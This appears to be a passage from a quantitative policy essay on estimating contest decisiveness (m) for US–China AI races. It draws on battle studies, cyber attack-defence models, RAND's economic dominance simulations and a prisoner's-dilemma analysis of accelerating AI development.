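The Second World War estimate is probably less precise than it looks. The ratios of combat power in the data range from 0.1326 to 7.54, which are reciprocals, and their median is 1. This suggests that the 188 observations are 94 engagements, each counted twice, once from each side. If so, the standard error should be about 0.96, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.5 to 5.3. That is still well above the interval for the European battles, 0.47 to 0.94.

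Hwang concludes that being slightly stronger than one's opponent brings a large benefit only in the Second World War data. Technology may have made battles more decisive, but he also changed the measure of effort. Two armies of 20,000 can differ a lot in weapons, training and position, and a measure that includes some of these differences should predict the winner better than a count of soldiers does. We therefore can't tell from the two estimates how much of the increase in decisiveness came from technology.

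The European battles also provide some evidence for the ratio form over the difference form. Hwang fitted a more general formula with an extra parameter that equals 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form. His estimate was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22. The observed results are about 300,000 times more probable under his best-fitting ratio form than under his best-fitting difference form. The data can distinguish the two forms because the armies ranged from 1,000 to 260,000 soldiers. AI inputs also vary enormously in size, but luck may not work the same way in research as in battle.

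His alternative estimates for the general formula show how misleading a decisiveness value can be without its formula. The value ranges from 0.75 to 13.9 depending on which battles and controls he included, but its units change with the extra parameter. When converted to m for an army of 15,000, the median size, all of these estimates lie between 0.63 and 0.95.

Hwang's *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war* (2011) uses battle data to study military spending and the choice between war and settlement. Answers to such questions depend heavily on the estimate of m. In the guns-and-butter model, two equal rivals with everything at stake would each put 41% of their resources into arms if m were 0.70, and 77% if it were 3.42.

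### What a noisy measure of effort does

Random errors in measuring effort make a contest look less decisive than it is. If one side always puts in twice as much effort as the other and m is 2, the stronger side wins 80% of the time. An observer who mistakes the weaker side for the stronger one in a quarter of the contests will see the "stronger" side win only 65% of the time and estimate m at 0.89. If m were really 4, the same mistakes would produce an estimate of 1.37, so a true difference of 2 in m would appear as a difference of about 0.5.

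Other errors can push the estimate up. If larger armies also tend to have better weapons, an observer who counts only soldiers will attribute some of the weapons' effect to the number of soldiers. Jia and colleagues note that morale, intelligence and logistics help to win battles but are hard to quantify, so nobody can add them to a total. Researchers have also used casualties to measure effort in civil wars, which is risky because casualties depend partly on how the fighting went.

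Another problem is that rivals adjust their effort to how the contest is going. Jia and colleagues illustrate this with Jia's earlier study of American professional basketball. Teams that have secured first place or can no longer reach the playoffs may stop trying, and coaches often rest their best players once a game is settled. Jia therefore excluded all games after 31 March and any game in which one team led by at least 20 points after three quarters.

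In an AI race, this feedback could bias the estimate of m in either direction. The estimate will be too high if a losing laboratory gives up, because low effort will then coincide with defeat, and too low if the laboratory spends heavily to catch up and loses anyway. Economists try to remove this kind of bias with an instrumental variable, something that changes effort but has no other connection with the outcome. An earthquake that closed one side's chip factories might qualify, if it did no other damage to that side's research.

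The same difficulties affect evidence about international disputes. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Kenkel and Carroll, 2019) reports that the capability ratio, the usual measure of states' relative military strength, is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how militarized disputes end. An m close to zero, meaning that strength hardly matters, would produce this result, but so would a poor measure of strength, or a tendency for weaker states to enter only those disputes in which they care more than their opponents or have some hidden advantage.

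Kenkel and Carroll used machine learning to build a better predictor, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score. Its success suggests that the capability ratio failed at least partly because of poor measurement. However, the score can't simply replace effort in an estimate of m. Because the algorithm learned from past outcomes, its score already reflects how strongly each capability affects the result, and a regression on the score would mostly measure how well the algorithm had learned. Dupuy's combat power would have a milder version of this problem if he adjusted any part of it after seeing who won.

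Another approach is to measure several kinds of effort separately. Rotte and Schmidt, in *On the Production of Victory* (2002), treat several elements of military theory as inputs to success in battles from 1600 to 1973, much as economists treat labour and machinery as inputs to a factory's output. For AI, the inputs might be computing power, researchers and data. Each would have its own effect on the odds of winning, and defining a single m would require an agreed way of combining them.

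### What is missing for AI

There is no agreed measure of effort in AI, and the choice affects m even if every measurement is perfect. Under Gan's assumptions about research, for example, measuring effort by computing power instead of the pace of progress halves m.

It isn't even clear whose efforts to add together. Jia and colleagues recommend estimating contest functions from individual contestants, because a team's result also depends on how well its members coordinate and whether some leave the work to others. A country with several competing laboratories may not act as a team. Suppose one country has a single laboratory with 40 units of computing power, while another has two with 30 each. If m is 1, the second country wins 60% of the time whether or not its laboratories merge. If m is 2, it wins 69% of the time if they merge but only 53% if they stay separate, so comparing national totals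 would overstate its advantage if they stay separate.

There is also no agreed definition of victory. A laboratory could win by releasing the best model of the year, earning the most revenue or being the first to automate AI research. A country could win by gaining a military advantage that its rival can't remove. These contests may have very different values of m. The contests that happen often, such as the race to release the year's best model, have the smallest prizes, and their m may not apply to the larger contests.

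Estimating m requires many contest outcomes, and the contests people worry about most have never happened. Suppose that in each of 20 independent contests the leader has 1.71 times its rival's effort, and that it wins 12 of them. The best estimate of m is 0.76, but the 95% confidence interval extends from below zero to about 2.4. If m were really 1, narrowing that interval to 0.5 on either side would take about 240 contests. Successive generations of AI models don't provide independent contests, because a laboratory usually builds each generation on the one before.

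A very one-sided record doesn't help in estimating decisiveness. Jia and colleagues describe a condition, due to the mathematician Lester Ford, that each group must beat the other at least once, however the contestants are divided into two groups. If US laboratories had won every contest against Chinese ones, the estimate of the American advantage would grow without limit. The record would show that American laboratories were strong, but not how strong, or how much of their success came from greater effort.

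### Converting a lead in months into a chance of winning

People often describe the gap between US and Chinese AI models in months, which is not a unit that the ratio form can use. To convert it, one has to know how fast inputs are growing. If inputs grow by a factor of g every year and the follower is L months behind on the same path, the leader has g to the power L/12 times the follower's inputs. Its odds of winning are therefore

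$$g^{\,mL/12}$$

If inputs grow fivefold a year, a four-month lead gives the leader 1.71 times its rival's inputs, and a seven-month lead gives it 2.56 times. The table also includes slower and faster growth. All the figures are illustrations, not forecasts for particular countries.

| Lead | Yearly growth of inputs | Ratio of inputs | Leader wins, m = 1 | Leader wins, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
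| 4 months | Twofold | 1.26 | 56% | 72% |
| 4 months | Fivefold | 1.71 | 63% | 90% |
| 4 months | Tenfold | 2.15 | 68% | 96% |
| 7 months | Twofold | 1.50 | 60% | 83% |
| 7 months | Fivefold | 2.56 | 72% | 98% |
| 7 months | Tenfold | 3.83 | 79% | 99.5% |

The effect of a lead measured in months therefore depends on both decisiveness and the speed of growth. A four-month lead might matter more in AI than in shipbuilding even if both contests had the same m, because AI inputs grow faster. With fivefold annual growth and an m of 1, a four-month lead gives the same 63% chance of winning as it would with twofold growth and an m of 2.3. If growth slowed from fivefold to twofold a year while the leader stayed four months ahead, its chance would fall from 90% to 72% at m = 4, although small proportional leads would matter as much as before.

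Conversely, Gan's contest sensitivity of about 0.075 per month implies an m of about 0.65 if computing power doubles every six months and a month's lead means a month's growth in computing power. This is close to Hwang's estimate for the European battles, but the agreement isn't evidence for either number, since Gan chose the sensitivity to reproduce an assumed race.

A lead in months can also depend on things other than inputs. A laboratory might have three times its rival's computing power but be only four months ahead because the rival uses its chips better or learns from the leader's published work. If m is 1, the ratio of computing power gives the leader a 75% chance of winning, while the conversion from months gives it 63%. The 63% figure is probably better if the gap in models already reflects the rival's efficiency, and the 75% figure is probably better if the rival's shortage of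 chips has yet to affect its models. Release dates can also mislead, because companies may hold back finished models for different lengths of time.

A four-month lead today matters a lot if the race ends this year, but much less if it ends in ten years, because the follower has time to change its methods, spending or access to chips. The formula applies to the lead at the end of the race, which today's lead may not predict well.

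### Evidence about cyber conflict

Cyber conflict is probably the easiest area in which to estimate m for AI, because researchers can define success in advance and repeat an attack on a simulated network as often as they like. They can also vary the attacker's computing budget while keeping the defences the same. If a tenfold increase in the budget raised the success rate from 20% to 40%, the attacker's odds would rise by a factor of 2.7, which implies an m of about 0.43. Researchers could not estimate m just by comparing the success rates of an old and a new AI system, because they would also need to know how much more effort the new system represented.

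Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, offers a contest model of attack and defence with AI. An attacker invests a and a defender invests d, and the chance of a breach is

$$q = \frac{q_0\,h(a)}{q_0\,h(a) + (1-q_0)\,(1+\delta(a)\,d\,s)}$$

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach when neither side has invested in AI. The function h rises with a, because AI makes attacks more powerful. The function δ falls with a, because attackers also use AI to get around existing defences, which is the "adversarial discount" of the title. The parameter s determines how much each unit of defence helps.

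For example, let q₀ = 20%, h(a) = √(1 + a), δ(a) = 1/(1 + a), and s = 1.

| Attacker invests | Defender invests | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20.0% |
| 0 | 9 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 9 | 13.3% |
| 3 | 18 | 8.3% |
| 6 | 9 | 22.4% |

If AI only made attacks more powerful, an attacker that invested 3 against a defence of 9 would succeed 4.8% of the time. The other 8.5 percentage points come from weakening the defence.

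The model has no exponent m, but one can work out how strongly each side's effort affects the odds. Doubling the defender's investment never cuts the attacker's odds by more than half, so the defender's effort always behaves as if m were below 1. Under the conditions Bono uses to show that the model has at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest, doubling the attacker's investment can raise its odds up to fourfold, which corresponds to an m of up to 2. A single value of m for cyber conflict could therefore misrepresent both sides. These limits follow from the model's functions, not from measurements.

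Bono focuses instead on the "arms race ratio", which compares the effect of one more unit of attack with that of one more unit of defence. In the example, the ratio starts at 0.5, so defence is initially twice as effective, and it reaches 3.9 when the attacker has invested 3 units and the defender 9. Much of this change arises because one more unit adds a third to the attacker's investment but only a ninth to the defender's. At those investments, a 1% increase in attack raises the attacker's odds by about 0.9%, while a 1% increase in defence lowers them by about 0.7%. The ratio is therefore closer to measuring what Jervis asked about, the cost of offsetting a rival's spending, than to measuring decisiveness.

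The paper's main result also concerns the advantage of attacking. A defender with many systems has to spread its investment over them, but it can recover some of the loss if signs of an attack on one system help it detect attacks on the others. Bono shows that if these signs are fully shared across systems, having more systems to protect gives the attacker no additional advantage. Suppose instead that there is no sharing, the attacker invests nothing in AI, and the defender divides its 9 units equally among nine systems. Each system then has an 11.1% chance of being breached, and an attacker that can try all nine independently has a 65% chance of breaching at least one. If each system were as well protected as a single system with all 9 units, that chance would be 20%.

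When companies connect more systems, attackers may succeed more often simply because they have more targets. An analyst could easily mistake this for a change in m and conclude that small leads in AI had become more important.

### Evidence about the economy

The phrase "decisive economic advantage" comes from a RAND Corporation report of the same name (Sytsma 2026) about competition between two economies with AGI. It means that economic feedback keeps widening an early lead until the follower can no longer effectively challenge the leader. The report's model tracks the gaps between the two economies in the quality of their technology, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Some versions also track a separate gap in capital.

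Sytsma identifies several ways for these gaps to grow. The best AI systems might speed up research on their successors. Even without that, widespread use could generate data that improve the technology, or profits that pay for more hardware. But technology also spreads to the follower, and capital takes time to adjust, both of which work against a growing gap. Sytsma ran simulations with thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some the economies converged, and in others a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance.

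A simpler calculation shows how this differs from decisiveness. Suppose one economy starts with a 10% lead and the gap is measured on a logarithmic scale. If the gap grows by 20% a year, the leader has 1.8 times the follower's capacity after ten years and 39 times after twenty. If the gap shrinks by 20% a year, the lead falls to 1% after ten years. This calculation involves no luck and no contest for a prize. If the two economies then fought a contest with m = 1, the one with 39 times the capacity would win 97% of the time. So a decisive economic advantage can make one side almost certain to win even when a small lead in effort barely affects the odds.

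The report's evidence therefore bears mainly on whether leads last and how concentrated the prize is, because a follower that can't catch up may lose most of the future gains. It doesn't measure m, and it isn't direct evidence about the real economy, since the simulations show what follows from their assumptions. For example, Sytsma assumes that AGI can perfectly replace human labour and that countries can deploy it reliably, and leaves out misuse and loss of control. The share of simulations that end in dominance would be a probability only if the ranges of assumptions reflected how likely each assumption was.

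The opposing view is that AGI will spread as earlier technologies did, with rivals imitating the leader and making their own investments. At no point would one economy take the whole prize. This is an objection to high prize concentration, and it could be right even if m were very high. For example, a small lead might nearly always decide who launched the best product each year, but the gains from each launch might last only until competitors copied it.

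If economic competition has no end point, it might be better to treat the output of the contest formula as market share. Economists could then estimate m from revenue. For example, if a company that spends twice as much as its only rival regularly gets 60% of their combined revenue, m is about 0.58. But this value might not apply to a race for a single prize.

How late a follower can usefully act also depends on what is widening the gap. Sytsma finds that a follower gains much more by responding while the gap is small. Late action rarely helps once AI is rapidly improving itself, but it can still delay or prevent dominance that depends on data or reinvestment. To judge whether it faces this danger, a government should therefore watch how quickly its rival is putting AI to use and reinvesting the proceeds, which is much more useful than measuring the rival's lead at one moment.

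### Evidence about military power

The battle estimates are the most direct evidence about m in war, but they need adjusting for a war between AI powers, partly because a war usually consists of many battles. With an m of 0.70, an army with twice its opponent's soldiers wins a single battle 62% of the time. If a war goes to whichever side wins at least three of five battles, the larger army wins the war 72% of the time, which corresponds to an m of 1.33. This assumes that the ratio of forces stays the same and no battle affects the next. If each victory also weakens the loser, the war will be even more decisive.

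Another reason is that armies with the same equipment can use it very differently. Hwang describes the political scientist Stephen Biddle's argument that doctrine and tactics largely determine who wins modern battles, so superior numbers are sometimes almost irrelevant. Similarly, a state with better military AI models might lose to one that had trained its officers to use slightly worse models well. An estimate of m based only on model quality would then be low, because it would leave out a large part of each side's effort.

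Claims about AI and military power often concern the advantage of one side or of the attacker rather than decisiveness. Suppose a war game shows that a force with AI-guided drones beats an equally large force without them 80% of the time. If only the size of the forces counts as effort, this is evidence that φ is 0.8. To estimate m, the organizers would have to repeat the game with different ratios of forces and see how quickly the odds changed. If the force with drones won more often when it attacked first, that would be evidence about f. Neither finding would show whether a country four months ahead in developing the drones would keep that lead long enough to use it.

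### Reporting results without an estimate

Without a good estimate of m, a modeller can still work out which conclusions depend on it. Some depend on it little or not at all. The condition for a first strike to be worthwhile doesn't involve m if f is already known, and the average spending of two equal rivals competing for a fixed prize hardly changes once m is above 2. For other conclusions, the modeller should calculate the result over a wide range of m and report the value at which the conclusion reverses.

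In the RAND model, two countries decide whether to accelerate AI development. Suppose again that accelerating doubles a country's effort, that being first is worth 100 more than being second, and that acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by 30. A country gains from accelerating alone only if this raises its chance of being first from 50% to more than 80%, which means odds above 4 to 1. Its odds are 2 to the power m, so the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma when m is above 2.

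Hwang's two estimates, 0.70 and 3.42, lie on opposite sides of this value. They come from battles, so they don't set limits on m for AI, but they show how much estimates of m can vary even within one kind of contest. A reasonable starting range is about 0.5 to 5, with the limit in which the greater effort always wins as an additional check. A modeller who used only m = 1 to simplify the algebra would find no dilemma.

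The value of m above which the countries face a prisoner's dilemma depends on the other assumptions. The next table shows this flip value under different assumptions.

| Cost to both countries | Accelerating multiplies effort by 1.5 | By 2 | By 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

If the cost is 50 or more, there is no prisoner's dilemma at any m, because accelerating alone can't raise a country's chance of being first by more than 50 percentage points. If the cost is 20 and accelerating quadruples effort, the dilemma exists at nearly every value of m in the suggested range. Between these extremes, whether the dilemma exists depends on m.

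Few readers will have an opinion about whether m is above 2, so the modeller should also translate the flip value into a prediction readers can judge. An m of 2 means that a country with twice its rival's effort wins four times out of five. If inputs grow fivefold a year, it also means that a country with a four-month lead wins about three times out of four. Readers should expect the prisoner's dilemma only if they think such a country would win more often than that.
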